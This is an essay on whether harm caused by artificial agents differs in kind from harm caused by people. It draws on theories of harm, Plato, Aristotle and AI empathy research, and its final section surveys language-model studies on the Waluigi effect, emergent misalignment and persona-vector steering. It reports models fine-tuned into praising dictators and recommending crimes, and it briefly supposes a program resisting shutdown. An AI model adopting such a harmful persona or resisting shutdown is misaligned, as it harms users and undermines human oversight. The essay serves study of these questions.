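# Whether artificial agents can cause harm of a different kind from harm done by people

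## What counts as harm, and what would make one harm different in kind from another

An artificial agent is a machine or program that acts on its surroundings without step-by-step human direction, such as a warehouse robot, a self-driving car, a chatbot that books flights, or software that sets the dose on a hospital pump. These agents sometimes injure people, often in ways a person could have. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists disagree about whether such harm is the same in kind as harm done by a person. A machine that injures someone resembles a falling rock in some ways and a person in others. The dispute draws on older work about what harm is and on recent attempts to define harm precisely enough for a program to avoid it.

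A hospital patient could receive ten times the right dose of a drug through an infusion pump, and survive with damaged kidneys, in four different ways. Lightning could send a surge through the pump. A tired nurse could misplace a decimal point and not check it. A nurse who wants the patient to suffer could enter the same dose on purpose. Or a program that reads the patient's chart, calculates the dose and runs the pump could get the calculation wrong, without anyone entering a number. A pathologist examining only the kidneys could not tell which of these had happened, but the patient and a judge would still want to know.

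### Harm as a comparison

To harm someone is to make them worse off. Northcott, in *Harm and Causation*, uses this to separate harm from mere badness: harm is something that a cause does to a person. That leaves open what the person is worse off than. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, take up what they describe as the most widely accepted answer, the counterfactual comparative account. It compares how the person fares with how they would have fared if the event had not happened:

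harm = (welfare without the event) − (welfare with the event), when this is positive; otherwise 0.

If the patient's welfare would be 80 on a scale of 0 to 100 without the overdose and is 50 with it, the harm is 30. It is 30 in all four stories, because the formula has no term for motive or for the kind of thing that caused the harm. In *Harm*, a defence of the account, Hanna (2015) quotes the philosopher Ben Bradley's point that a boulder harms the person it lands on in the same way whether it fell or somebody pushed it.

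Whether the overdose counts as a harm depends on what "without" means. Suppose the patient stood at 40 before treatment and would have stayed there with no drug. The overdose is then a benefit of 10 compared with no drug, but a harm of 30 compared with the correct dose. Richens and colleagues therefore name a default action for each comparison. The natural default is a placebo when measuring harm from a medicine, and standard clinical practice when measuring harm from a negligent medical decision. So the figure of 30 assumes that the patient was due the correct dose.

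The law gives more weight to the cause of harm. In *Harm and Self-Interest*, the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg uses the orthodox legal analysis, which defines harm as the invasion of an interest (a person has an interest in whatever they have a stake in, such as their health). He adds in a footnote that nature and bad luck can defeat an interest, but only human beings can invade one. An earthquake therefore does enormous harm in the ordinary sense but none in the usual legal sense. By the same definition, both nurses do legal harm and the storm does not. The dosing program is hard to place because no human being made the miscalculation, but human beings wrote the program and connected it to a patient.

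### When a second cause was waiting

The formula has a well-known defect, which philosophers call the preemption problem. It arises when one cause acts before another that would have done the same damage. Suppose the malicious nurse gives the overdose at noon. At one o'clock lightning strikes, and it would have driven the same amount of the drug into the patient if the reservoir had not already been empty. The patient would have ended up at 50 even without the nurse's act, so by the formula the harm is 50 − 50 = 0 and the nurse has harmed nobody.

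Hanna accepts a zero here, provided that it refers only to *overall* harm. An event can also be harmful *pro tanto*, meaning in some respect, as life-saving surgery is because it is invasive. The nurse's act is harmful in this weaker sense because it belongs to a group of events that together cost the patient their kidneys. Bradley finds this reply insufficient. In his counterexample, a man in a rage chokes a philosopher, whom he would have dismembered if he hadn't had anger-management training, and by the formula the choking benefits the philosopher.

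Hanna answers by using a different comparison for free acts. We compare how the victim fared with how the victim would have fared if the agent had not freely done any act of that type, and the agent's most basic intention determines the type. The choker's most basic intention was to hurt, so the right comparison is with a world in which he does not try to hurt anyone, and the philosopher is better off in that world.

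Under this repair, the same overdose can count as a harm when a person gives it and a benefit when a machine does, even if the patient's condition and what would otherwise have happened are the same. Suppose that the malicious nurse and the dosing program would each otherwise have delivered a fatal dose, which puts the patient at 0. The nurse acts freely and out of a wish to hurt, so the comparison is with no attempt to hurt, and the harm is 80 − 50 = 30. If the program does not act freely, its output counts as a mere event, so the comparison is with the fatal dose and the overdose is a benefit of 50. Bradley rejects this sort of result because he thinks an account of harm should treat acts and other events alike. Hanna's argument also assumes that people who act freely could have done otherwise. That premise is contested, and he concedes that anyone who rejects it should keep the original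 formula for everything. Thieme, in *The question-centered account of harm and benefit*, instead limits the comparison to certain relevant alternatives. Some philosophers think that none of the repairs so far works.

Researchers who want AI systems to avoid harm have run into the same problem. Richens and colleagues start from a disease that kills half of the people who go untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both leave 80% alive, so a program that looks only at survival rates would rank them equally. However, treatment 1 never kills anyone who would have lived, whereas one in ten patients on treatment 2 dies but would have recovered untreated. The expected harm is therefore 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2. To handle preemption, they block one of the causal paths. In the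 nurse example, this means holding fixed that the lightning did nothing to the patient while removing the nurse's act. The patient is then at 80, so the harm is again 30.

In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) reach the same verdict using a default level of welfare instead of a default action. On their definition, an event harms someone if it causes an outcome below that level and a different event would have led to something better. Their notion of cause lets the analyst hold some facts at their actual values while changing the event, which serves the same purpose as the blocked path. In one of their cases, a military drone bombs a refugee camp, killing everyone in it just before rebels would have done so. Beckers and colleagues want a definition on which the drone still harmed the refugees.

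The two groups disagree about the default. Beckers and colleagues object that a doctor who follows the guidelines, and whose patient then has a rare and severe allergic reaction, has taken the default action. By Richens and colleagues' measure, that doctor has done no harm, which seems wrong. Beckers and colleagues also object that choosing which path to block gives the modeller too much freedom. Richens and colleagues answer that Beckers and colleagues' definition attributes harm to some harmless actions and becomes unworkable outside small models. Both sides' objections look fair, but the two accounts still agree that the same equations cover a heart attack, a thief and a drone.

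A machine could affect the choice of default, the outcome against which harm is measured. Beckers and colleagues describe a system that reads brain scans more accurately than doctors do overall but misses an operable tumour in one patient, who dies. A human reader would probably have caught it. The family measures the death against a human diagnosis, while the hospital measures it against what could have happened under the best available policy, which was to use the system. The definition of harm shows that they disagree about the default, but leaves the choice to them. So using a machine can change how much harm was done, if people are entitled to expect a different standard of care from it, but that would still be a difference of amount rather than kind.

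### Harm and wrong

Richens and colleagues discuss two cases in which a lesser injury prevents a greater one. In the first, a thief steals a dollar from Bob, which prevents a more skilled thief from stealing two. In the second, a bystander shoots Bob dead, painlessly, because it is the only way to spare him death by torture. The cases have the same causal structure, but people tend to say that the thief harmed Bob and the bystander did not. Hanna attributes reactions like these to people moralising harm, meaning that they are more willing to call an act harmful when they think it wrong or ill-intentioned.

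Feinberg distinguishes harms from wrongs, which are violations of a duty or a right. In *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs*, Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark (2024) apply this distinction to software and argue that most writing on "algorithmic harm" blurs it. In their example of a harm without a wrong, an automated system justifiably selects an employee for a layoff, which leaves the employee worse off. In their example of a wrong without a harm, a hiring program rejects a qualified applicant because she belongs to a protected group. She disliked the company, would have turned the job down and has happily accepted another, so the rejection leaves her no worse off. Such cases are uncommon, and Feinberg himself thought that few wrongs do no harm at all.

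Three of the four hospital stories are easy to classify with this distinction. The storm harms the patient but wrongs nobody, so it is a natural evil in the old division between natural and moral evil. Both nurses wrong the patient, though in different ways. *Criminalizing Endangerment*, a comment on the criminal-law theorist R. A. Duff, explains his view that an attack expresses hostility towards its victim, while conduct that merely endangers someone expresses at most indifference. Duff concludes that the two are different kinds of moral wrong even when they do equal harm.

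The fourth story is harder, because committing a wrong seems to require a particular sort of being. A moral agent has duties and can rightly be blamed for breaking them. A moral patient is a being that can be harmed or wronged. A newborn baby is a moral patient but not yet a moral agent. The dosing program is an artificial agent, but that label describes only how it operates and leaves open whether it has duties. If it has none, someone may still have wronged the patient by installing it. Diberardino and colleagues make a similar point that an earthquake cannot wrong anyone, but building shoddily in an earthquake zone can.

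Two more terms describe the opposite of injury. Caring conduct is behaviour that meets another's needs, whatever produces it, so the dosing program shows caring conduct whenever it gives the right dose. Concern is the attitude of minding how another fares, for that other's sake. Either can occur without the other, since the malicious nurse may have shown caring conduct for months without concern, and the tired nurse may have had a great deal of concern and still misplaced the decimal point.

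### A test for a difference in kind

Two injuries with the same physical outcome can differ in several ways that people care about:

- What the cause was able to do. A nurse can notice that the patient is in distress and stop the pump, and a storm cannot. What a program can do depends on how people built it.
- What it was aiming at, if it was aiming at anything.
- Whether anybody wronged the patient.
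- How the injury feels to the person who has it, including what it is like to know that somebody meant it.
- Who answers for it afterwards. With the nurses the first candidate is obvious. With the program it might be the hospital, the manufacturer, the doctor who signed off on its use, or nobody.
- How far it spreads. A nurse's slip reaches one patient, while a faulty calculation in a program can recur on every pump that runs it.

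Some of these may be differences of kind and others only differences of amount. A difference is one of kind if it would remain even when both harms did the same amount of damage.

Spread is a useful first test case. If the faulty program runs in 400 hospitals and one patient in each loses 30 points, the total loss is 12,000. That is far worse than one nurse's mistake, but the fair comparison is with 400 nurses who each misplace a decimal point, which also adds up to 12,000. If nothing important separates those two disasters, the program's reach made the harm larger but not different in kind. If something does separate them (perhaps that the 400 errors had a single source, or that 400 nurses would have had 400 chances to notice), it needs a separate argument. The case of the two nurses gives a clearer result, because the patient loses 30 points either way but only one nurse acted out of hostility.

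The test is easy to misapply when feelings are involved. If the patient learns of the nurse's malice and lies awake over it for months, that distress is a further loss of welfare, and the harm might be 40 instead of 30. The right comparison is then with a careless overdose whose harm is also 40. The test must also exclude trivial differences, such as the colour of the pump, which would remain even if the damage were equal. A difference counts only if it bears on what the victim has suffered or on how anyone ought to respond to it.

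A difference can also pass the test without being a difference in *harm*. On the counterfactual account, the careless nurse and the malicious nurse do the patient the same harm but commit different wrongs. Likewise, the 30 points lost to the dosing program may be exactly the harm a nurse would have done, even if the program commits a different wrong or none.

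## Whether the power to harm and the power to care come together

The malicious nurse knew which dose would ruin the patient's kidneys because nurses learn which dose is safe. Cases like this suggest that whatever can care for people can also harm them to the same degree. If this symmetry claim holds for machines, any program that can look after patients well could also injure them equally well. If it fails, a machine, unlike a nurse, might have only the power to harm or, as some engineers hope, only the power to care.

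### Skill as a power for opposites

In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates argues for a version of the claim against Polemarchus, who thinks justice means helping friends and harming enemies. Socrates says that the boxer who is best at landing a blow is also best at guarding against one, and that whoever knows best how to guard against a disease is also best at spreading it unnoticed. So anyone expert at guarding money must also be expert at stealing it. Polemarchus has just agreed that in peacetime a just man is especially useful for keeping deposits safe, so Socrates concludes that the just man is a kind of thief. Polemarchus rejects this but can't find the mistake, and says he no longer knows what he meant.

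Plato goes further in *Hippias (minor)*. Socrates argues that someone who misses with a bow on purpose is a better archer than someone who misses by accident, and that a mind that harms a body on purpose is more skilled at healing than one that does it by mistake. By that standard, the malicious nurse is better at nursing than the tired one. Socrates finally applies the same reasoning to character and concludes that whoever does wrong on purpose is the better man, if such a man exists. *The Sage and the Sophist* reports the view of a scholar named O'Brien that Plato uses this "if" to allude to a doctrine he discusses openly elsewhere, that nobody does wrong voluntarily.

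Aristotle, in *Metaphysics*, explains why skills should work like this. A hot thing can only heat, he says, but medicine can produce both disease and health. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. A skill is a kind of knowledge, and this knowledge consists in an account of what something is. In medicine it is an account of health.
2. An account of a thing also tells you what it is to lack that thing. If health is a correct balance of elements in the body, as Greek doctors thought, disease is the lack of that balance.
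3. So whoever has the skill knows how to bring about either one.
4. Nobody can make the same patient healthy and ill at once. A hot thing must heat whatever it touches that can take heat, but if medicine worked that way, a doctor who met a patient would have to cure and poison in the same moment.
5. So something other than the skill must settle which of the two happens. Aristotle says that it is desire or choice.

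Scholars disagree about how much of this belongs to the skill itself. The philosopher Kim Frost reads medicine as a single power that can be exercised by healing or by harming, so the power to poison is part of being a doctor. *Rational Powers and Knowledge of Counterparts in Aristotle* (2026) argues instead that the skill only enables the doctor to know what health and disease are, and that desire moves the doctor to act. On this reading, a poisoner needs a desire to harm as well as medical knowledge. The paper cites Aristotle's remark that people with medical knowledge do not always heal, because something other than knowledge is in control, and a comment by the translator W. D. Ross that the same knowledge goes with a desire to cure in one case and a desire to kill in the other.

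The dosing program fits the 2026 reading better than a nurse does. Suppose it models how the drug level in a patient's blood rises and falls, and searches for the dose that keeps that level as close as possible to a target. If a programmer reversed one sign, so that the program searched for the dose that took the level as far as possible from the target, it would become a poisoning program with exactly the same model of the patient. The sign has the role that Aristotle gives to desire, whether or not it should be called a desire. It is also much easier to change than a nurse's desires, and someone who knows no medicine could change it.

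### Whether the two powers are equal

The words "to the same degree" are harder to defend. Aristotle himself says that medicine deals with health in its own right and with disease only incidentally. *Rational Powers and Knowledge of Counterparts in Aristotle* explains that this is because health is one condition, while there are innumerable ways to fall short of it. This makes damage far easier than repair. Suppose the infusion pump can deliver any whole number of milligrams from 1 to 1,000, and only doses from 41 to 60 treat the patient properly. A program with no knowledge of medicine that picked doses at random would be wrong 98% of the time.

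Knowledge does help with harm that has to be precise or hidden. Socrates's example was someone who could spread a disease *and escape detection*, which is much harder than making people ill. A random overdose arouses suspicion, but someone who wants a poisoning to look like the patient's own illness needs to understand that illness. The symmetry claim is therefore plausible for skilled injury, which gets easier as the ability to heal improves, but false for crude damage, which was always possible.

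The two powers are exactly equal for one kind of harm, the withholding of help. A pump that can raise the hospital patient from 40 to 80 can also deprive the patient of those 40 points by staying off, if the patient was due the treatment. Aristotle likewise counts the absence of a captain who would have steered the ship to safety as the cause of the shipwreck, and *Rational Powers and Knowledge of Counterparts in Aristotle* applies the principle to a doctor who causes disease by not giving the medicine.

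Engineers could try to keep the power to care and remove the power to harm by fitting the pump with a valve that never releases more than 60 milligrams. This would rule out the tenfold overdose, but the pump could still do harm by staying off. Some researchers in machine ethics, the field that tries to build ethical behaviour into machines, want similar limits on decisions. *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) sets out the separate positions of eight of them and their commentators. Susan and Michael Anderson want machines that can make ethical decisions but cannot act unethically, and they would blame the designers and builders for any misbehaviour. Poulsen would let a care robot adapt to a patient's values, but only within situations that its designers had fixed in advance.

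The psychologist Jonas Kaplan doubts that this can work for general-purpose systems. Crable, in *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, quotes him as saying that a model flexible enough to do things nobody anticipated will also be able to do *negative* things nobody anticipated. This is close to Socrates's argument about guards and thieves. Kaplan's point applies to a program that can take over most of a nurse's work, because nobody can list everything the program might do. It doesn't apply to a pump with a valve, which does one job and whose designers can make such a list.

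Crable also reports early findings by Kaplan's doctoral student Roshni Lulla. With a little prompting, chatbots took on callous and manipulative personalities, often darker than the prompts had asked for, while strongly kind prompts only made them "kind of neutral". This is weak evidence that machines become harmful more readily than caring, because the article gives no figures and the chatbots had presumably been through safety training, which may have left little room to make them kinder. Research on persona directions, which track character traits in a model's internal activity, tests the question more directly.

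### What skill leaves out

The argument that the just man is a thief goes wrong when it treats justice as a skill. Paul Shorey, who translated the *Republic*, says in a note that Plato made this mistake on purpose, and that Aristotle answered it by distinguishing a faculty from a habit, meaning a settled state of character. A just guard knows how to empty the strongbox, but the guard's justice is a settled unwillingness to do so, which can't be used for theft as a skill can. Stefou, in *Does the Good Man Do Injustice Voluntarily?*, defends the *Hippias Minor* on similar grounds, arguing that the just man refuses to do injustice because he does not desire it.

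Plato gives a different argument a little later in the *Republic*, where Socrates says that harming people is no more the function of a just man than cooling things is the function of heat. On this view, goodness is like Aristotle's hot things, which have only one effect, rather than like medicine. But Socrates assumes that harming people means making them less just, and ruined kidneys would not count as harm in that sense. So the argument can't show that a good nurse never injures a patient. The more modest point about character still holds, and it applies to concern as well. A nurse can use medical knowledge to harm a patient, but a nurse who does so has stopped acting out of concern.

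A landslide seems to refute the symmetry claim more simply. It can bury a village, but it cannot mind how the villagers fare, so harming must require less than caring does. The comparison isn't quite fair, because it sets the least demanding kind of harm against the most demanding kind of care. Rain that ends a drought does the villagers good, and it doesn't mind how they fare either. Harm and care match much better when each is paired with its equal:

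| Harm | Care | What both require |
|---|---|---|
| Damage: a landslide buries a house | Benefit: rain ends a drought | An effect on someone's welfare |
| Skilled injury: a poisoning passes for illness | Skilled help: a doctor finds the right dose | Knowledge of what keeps the person well, and something that settles how to use it |
| Betrayal: a nurse sells a patient's secrets | Loyalty: a nurse keeps them under pressure | A bond of trust |
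| Cruelty: a nurse gives an overdose to make the patient suffer | Concern: a nurse stays late because the patient is frightened | An understanding that the other person can suffer, and an attitude towards it |

Carelessness has no counterpart in the table. A lack of concern can be enough to make an injury a wrong, as with the tired nurse, who wronged the patient through indifference at most. But a benefit never counts as an act of care merely because whoever provided it lacked malice. This asymmetry matters for machines, which may lack both concern and malice.

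The dosing program can clearly do what the top two rows describe. Whether it can betray patients is more doubtful, even if they rely completely on the pump, because drivers also rely on bridges, and a bridge that collapses does not betray them. A chatbot that invites people to confide in it may be a harder case. Whether a program can be cruel or concerned depends on what it takes to understand that someone is suffering, a question that psychologists who study empathy have divided into parts.

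### Knowing a feeling and sharing it

In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) divide empathy into three parts. Cognitive empathy is the ability to recognise what someone else feels. Emotional empathy is sharing the feeling, so that another person's sadness makes you sad. Motivational empathy is an intrinsic interest in protecting or improving the other person's wellbeing, which is close to what "concern" means here.

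The malicious nurse needs only cognitive empathy, which is enough to recognize which patients are frightened and what would frighten them more. *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* argues that machines will probably do well at cognitive empathy and that current ones lack the other two parts of empathy. If a chatbot writes that it shares a user's grief, the statement is untrue, however well phrased.

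Several writers conclude that such machines resemble people with psychopathy (some of them say "sociopathy"), a condition in which someone feels little or no concern for the pain of others. The philosopher Catrin Misselhorn, writing in Stuff (2024), holds that empathy requires feeling what the other's emotion is like, and thinks that "empathetic" AI is closer to psychopathy. Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues argue in *Preventing antisocial robots* (2023) that engineers promote sociopathic behaviour by working on recognising emotions and performing the right response while leaving out feeling. Crable writes that people with sociopathy can likewise learn, in a purely intellectual way, how to react to others' emotions, and that this hardly prevents them from doing harm.

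In *In principle obstacles for empathic AI*, Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather (2021) similarly argue that AI cannot replace human empathy in health care, and that improving current kinds of AI would not change this. According to *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024), they and others hold that patients must perceive their carer as motivated by the intrinsic value of their wellbeing. But a good enough imitation could meet this requirement, because the requirement is only about what patients perceive. Ruling out imitation would take a further premise, perhaps that deceiving patients about concern is wrong or that the deception won't last.

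*Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings*, a plan for a research review, objects that these critics set too strict a standard for empathy. Health care usually defines empathy as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding, and a machine could plausibly do both. That standard may be good enough for a triage chatbot, but it is a poor guide to the risk of harm because the malicious nurse could meet it too.

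The comparison with psychopathy also has problems. People with psychopathy have desires, interests and fears. One of them might cheat a patient for money, or hold back for fear of prison. The dosing program neither wants money nor fears prison. Crable mentions a version of this difference and counts it against the machines, since neither pain nor fear of death inhibits them. But a program also lacks most of the reasons that a person with psychopathy has for hurting anyone. Even without fear or greed, a program can still do harm in pursuit of a target that people gave it or that it acquired in training, and it might even resist being switched off because that would keep it from the target.

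Crable also defines sociopathy as *impaired* empathy, which suggests that the person lacks a capacity most members of the species have. A thermostat doesn't have impaired empathy. The program and the person with psychopathy share a narrower trait, which is that another's pain does not, by itself, give either of them a reason to stop. This similarity is serious, but we can't use it to predict when a machine will cause harm, because the machine lacks the motives that make the person's behavior partly predictable.

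### Whether concern needs vulnerability

Christov-Moore and colleagues think that preventing sociopathic robots requires artificial agents that are themselves vulnerable. Crable describes a design that two members of the group, Antonio Damasio and Kingson Man, outlined in 2019, in which a machine would treat certain internal variables as its own "health" and try to keep them in balance. Bad actions would upset the balance and good ones would steady it. Damasio says that such a machine must behave "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself". *Why care resists coding* describes care as an embodied practice in which both sides are vulnerable. It argues mainly against machines that replace a clinician's contact with patients, and accepts that machines that only assist the clinician may be compatible with care.

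Vulnerability alone is not enough to produce concern for others. People with psychopathy bleed, fall ill and fear punishment, yet they lack that concern. The important part of Damasio and Man's design is the link between what happens to other people and the machine's own variables, which engineers would have to add separately.

It is also unclear whether the link would produce concern for others. A machine that spares a patient because its own health reading would otherwise drop is protecting itself. If it found a way to keep the reading steady while the patient suffered, it would have no reason to spare anyone. A defender could reply that human sympathy may also have begun as discomfort at someone else's distress, and we don't dismiss it for that reason. That seems a fair point about how concern could begin, but the machine still isn't sparing the patient for the patient's sake.

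Giving a machine something to lose also carries risks. The philosopher Alejandro Rosas, in his contribution to Poulsen and colleagues, says that artificial agents should never be free to abandon moral thinking for self-interested reasons, as people sometimes do. A machine with nothing to lose has no such reasons. Giving it something to lose could supply them, and might also make it able to suffer. *Artificial consciousness* describes a robot with a simulated pain system, which its designer meant as a step towards empathy, and reports a call for a moratorium on research into artificial consciousness until 2050 because such machines might suffer. Other researchers discuss building consciousness without suffering. But if vulnerability is meant to restrain a machine by making it mind being hurt, removing the suffering might also remove the restraint.

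The psychologist Paul Bloom rejects the assumption behind the remedy, that shared feeling keeps people from harming one another. Festor and colleagues summarise his view as holding that human empathy is limited, biased and selective, and that people extend it more readily to loved ones than to strangers. A nurse who shares one child's fear might move that child ahead of a sicker one. Bloom also argues that shared feeling can lead to cruelty, because people who feel a victim's pain may want the culprit to suffer for it. The same nurse might handle a patient roughly after treating the woman he had beaten.

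Bloom and his co-authors see an advantage for machines here. In tests they report in *In praise of empathic AI* (2024), ChatGPT, unlike people, did not tend to avoid expressing empathy for strangers and did not tire of expressing it. *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI* (2026) points out that experiments with short emotional passages are the basis for claims that machines are better at empathy than people. Writing a kind reply to a paragraph is very different from looking after someone for months, and the tests measure what the machine expresses, which is at most caring conduct.

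Still, Bloom's argument weakens the case for making machines feel. A nurse can care about how a patient does without sharing the patient's terror, and may give better treatment by staying calm. If so, the dosing program lacks something that would make it reliably use what it knows about the patient for the patient's benefit. At present, people provide this by setting a target for the program, and they can set the wrong one.

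## How helpful and harmful conduct are related inside language models

Reversing one sign turned the imaginary dosing program into a poisoning program. Researchers can run a real test on language models, the programs behind chatbots. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, then train it further to answer as a helpful assistant. Researchers can record the numbers the model computes while producing an answer, change some of them, and see what it writes instead. If skilled help and skilled harm draw on the same abilities, a fairly small change inside a helpful model should make it harmful.

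### The Waluigi effect

Nardo (2023) proposed an early version of this idea in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-Post)*, published on the forum LessWrong. Nardo conjectured that training a language model to have a good trait makes it easier to elicit the opposite trait. The name comes from Nintendo's video games, where Waluigi is the scheming rival of the hero Luigi. Nardo uses "luigi" for a character who really has the trait and "waluigi" for one who only pretends to.

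*The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* argues that training a model to have a trait makes the opposite trait easier to elicit, and gives three reasons. First, people tend to write down a rule where somebody breaks it, so a forum banner that forbids a topic suggests that users keep raising it. Second, stories with a hero usually have a villain with the reverse traits. Third, describing a character takes far more information than reversing one. A model has to learn a great deal before it can portray politeness or deceit at all, but after that it needs very little information to specify whether a character has the trait or its opposite.

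Information theory can quantify the third reason. If a model gives a character probability *p*, picking out that character takes −log₂ *p* bits of information, where one bit is the information in a yes-or-no choice between equally likely answers. Suppose a very particular sort of dishonest nurse has a probability of 1 in 1,024, so picking her out takes 10 bits. If a prompt has already described her honest counterpart in detail, the dishonest nurse's probability might rise to 1 in 8. Picking her out then takes only 3 more bits, because the description of the honest nurse has already supplied the other 7.

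A reply on the same forum, *thoughts on the waluigi effect*, argues that this saving should disappear for simple traits. A model trained on much of the internet has learned what "unkind" means. If an unkind character takes 3 bits to specify from the start, asking for a kind one first saves nothing. The reply also questions whether a character has one exact opposite. The opposite of a therapist might be a client, or someone who secretly attacks the client's mental health. Both objections matter for care and harm, because kindness is a simple trait in this sense and the opposite of concern could be malice or indifference.

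Nardo added a second conjecture, that long conversations tend to end with the waluigi in control. A sincere character never misbehaves, so one rude line rules it out, whereas a polite line fits both characters. But each polite line is still evidence for the sincere character. If the two are equally likely at first and the waluigi misbehaves in half of its lines, the chance at the start that the conversation will ever turn is 50%, not 100%, and after ten polite lines the odds are 1,024 to 1 in favour of the sincere character. The conjecture is more plausible if the model has access to only the last few lines, because a few polite lines are never enough evidence to make the waluigi very unlikely.

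The evidence in the post is weak, consisting mainly of conversations in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, became rude and did not become polite again. The conversations come from a list of examples of Bing behaving badly, so they can't show how often this happened. They also don't compare a model before and after training for politeness, which is what the main conjecture is about.

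### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues found a much stronger effect by accident and described it in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that already behaved as a helpful assistant, by training it a little further on a small set of 6,000 pieces of code with security holes. When they then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to code, it sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes.

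Another model scored every answer from 0 to 100 on alignment (roughly, how well the answer respects human interests) and on coherence. An answer counted as misaligned only if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, a threshold that excluded gibberish. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) gives a figure of 50%, but Nadaf's figures are easier to interpret because Nadaf reports the questions used.

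Models that Betley and colleagues fine-tuned on secure code gave no misaligned answers. When they used insecure code but presented it as material for a security course, the broad misbehaviour largely disappeared. Since this code was nearly identical to the code that had produced the misbehaviour, the effect seems to depend on what the examples imply about whoever would write them. A programmer who gives a customer unsafe code without saying so is probably careless or hostile, which isn't true of one who writes the same code for a class.

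The effect also appears when models are fine-tuned on bad advice instead of bad code. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, fine-tuned four openly available models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. Between 17% and 35% of the models' answers to the eight questions were then misaligned, compared with at most 0.4% after fine-tuning on good advice from the same fields.

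Other attempts have been less successful. When Nadaf fine-tuned a smaller model on the two code sets, 1.8 to 5.2% of its answers were misaligned after the insecure code and 4.5 to 8.0% after the educational version, the opposite of the expected result. Nadaf also cites a 2026 paper by Schreiber and Goldstein, which found that the effect mostly does not appear in open models. The effect is real, but its size varies a lot with the model and the training method, and the expected difference between insecure and educational code may not hold for small models.

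The Waluigi effect is a conjecture about training towards good conduct. Betley and colleagues trained their model towards bad conduct, so the emergent misalignment they found doesn't confirm it. Their finding bears more directly on the symmetry claim. Beckmann and Butlin argue that examples of insecure code can't plausibly have taught a model how to give malicious medical advice, so the model must already have been able to give it, and the fine-tuning made it more likely to do so.

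### Computing a persona direction

At every stage of its processing, a language model represents the text so far as a list of several thousand numbers. We can treat each list as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A persona direction is a direction in that space along which the points move as the answers show more of some trait. The simplest way to find one has four steps:

1. Record the model's internal activity on a set of harmful answers and take the average.
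2. Do the same for a set of harmless answers.
3. Subtract the harmless average from the harmful one.
4. Divide the result by its length, which leaves an arrow of length one.

In a hypothetical model with only two internal numbers, two harmful answers sit at (4, 3) and (6, 5), and two harmless ones sit at (1, 1) and (3, −1). The harmful answers average (5, 4) and the harmless ones average (2, 0). Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gives (3, 4), which has length √(3² + 4²) = 5. Dividing by that length gives the direction (0.6, 0.8).

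To see where a new answer at (2, 1) falls along this direction, multiply the matching numbers and add: 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. By the same sum the harmless average scores 1.2 and the harmful average 6.2, so the new answer looks harmless. Researchers can now *steer* the model by changing the point while it is composing the answer:

| Change to (2, 1) | New point | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Add five lengths of the direction | (5, 5) | 7 |
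| Subtract five lengths | (−1, −3) | −3 |
| Remove the direction entirely (subtract two lengths) | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 |

The evidence about care and harm comes from what the model writes after the arrow is added or subtracted. The arithmetic alone shows nothing about them, because it works for any two groups of answers, including answers about cats and answers about dogs.

In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen and colleagues prompted models to show a trait and then to suppress it, and computed a direction from the contrast. Beckmann and Butlin report that the paper covered evil, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and making things up, and in further analyses optimism, impoliteness, apathy and humour. Adding the evil direction produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it suppressed them. The directions also predicted how narrow fine-tuning would change a model's personality.

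In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang and colleagues (2025) started with a version of GPT-4o that was already misaligned. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activity into a very large number of features, only a few of which are active at any moment. They then looked for the features that had changed most from the original model. The dominant one represented a toxic persona. Misalignment increased when they strengthened this feature and decreased when they weakened it.

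Beckmann and Butlin add that steering works best in the middle layers of a model and has almost no effect in the last ones. This suggests that the direction affects which of the model's abilities go into the answer, since if it only changed the tone of a finished answer, steering in the last layers should work too. Aristotle similarly thought that desire determines how a doctor uses medicine.

Chen and colleagues contrasted evil with the suppression of evil, so the opposite end of their direction represents an answer without malice. Such an answer could be considerate or merely correct, since something can lack malice without being considerate, as the lightning in the hospital did.

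### Whether the harmful persona was there already

There are two main explanations of why training a language model on bad examples of one narrow task can make it behave badly on others. The first is that the examples serve as evidence about their author, and an author who is reckless about code is probably reckless about medicine too. This explanation requires the model to have some representation of such an author before the bad training begins. The second is that the changes that help with the bad task also happen to affect unrelated behaviour.

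Nadaf tested a model with 14 billion parameters that nobody had yet fine-tuned to misbehave. The model read the same answer twice, once after a description of the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a description of the speaker as cautious. Because the answer was identical, any difference in the model's internal activity had to come from the description. Nadaf repeated this in four unrelated fields and got four small sets of directions in that activity, which overlapped about 650 times as much as random sets would.

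Fine-tuning on bad advice normally left the model misaligned in 27.7% of its answers. When Nadaf removed the bundle from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning, the rate was 0.0%, while removing a random bundle of the same size left it at 27.5%. Adding the bundle to the model before fine-tuning, at increasing strength, raised the rate from 0.0% to 45.4%, while a random addition of equal strength had no effect. This is good causal evidence that the persona existed before the fine-tuning and that the fine-tuning acted through it.

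Other measurements in the same work do not rule out the by-product explanation. The first step of training on insecure code pushed the model towards harmful answers more strongly than the first step on the educational version, but the difference was only about 7% of the push the two had in common. A first step on ordinary friendly chat pushed the model more strongly than either. Nadaf concludes that intent has a small effect in addition to a general drift that nobody has yet explained.

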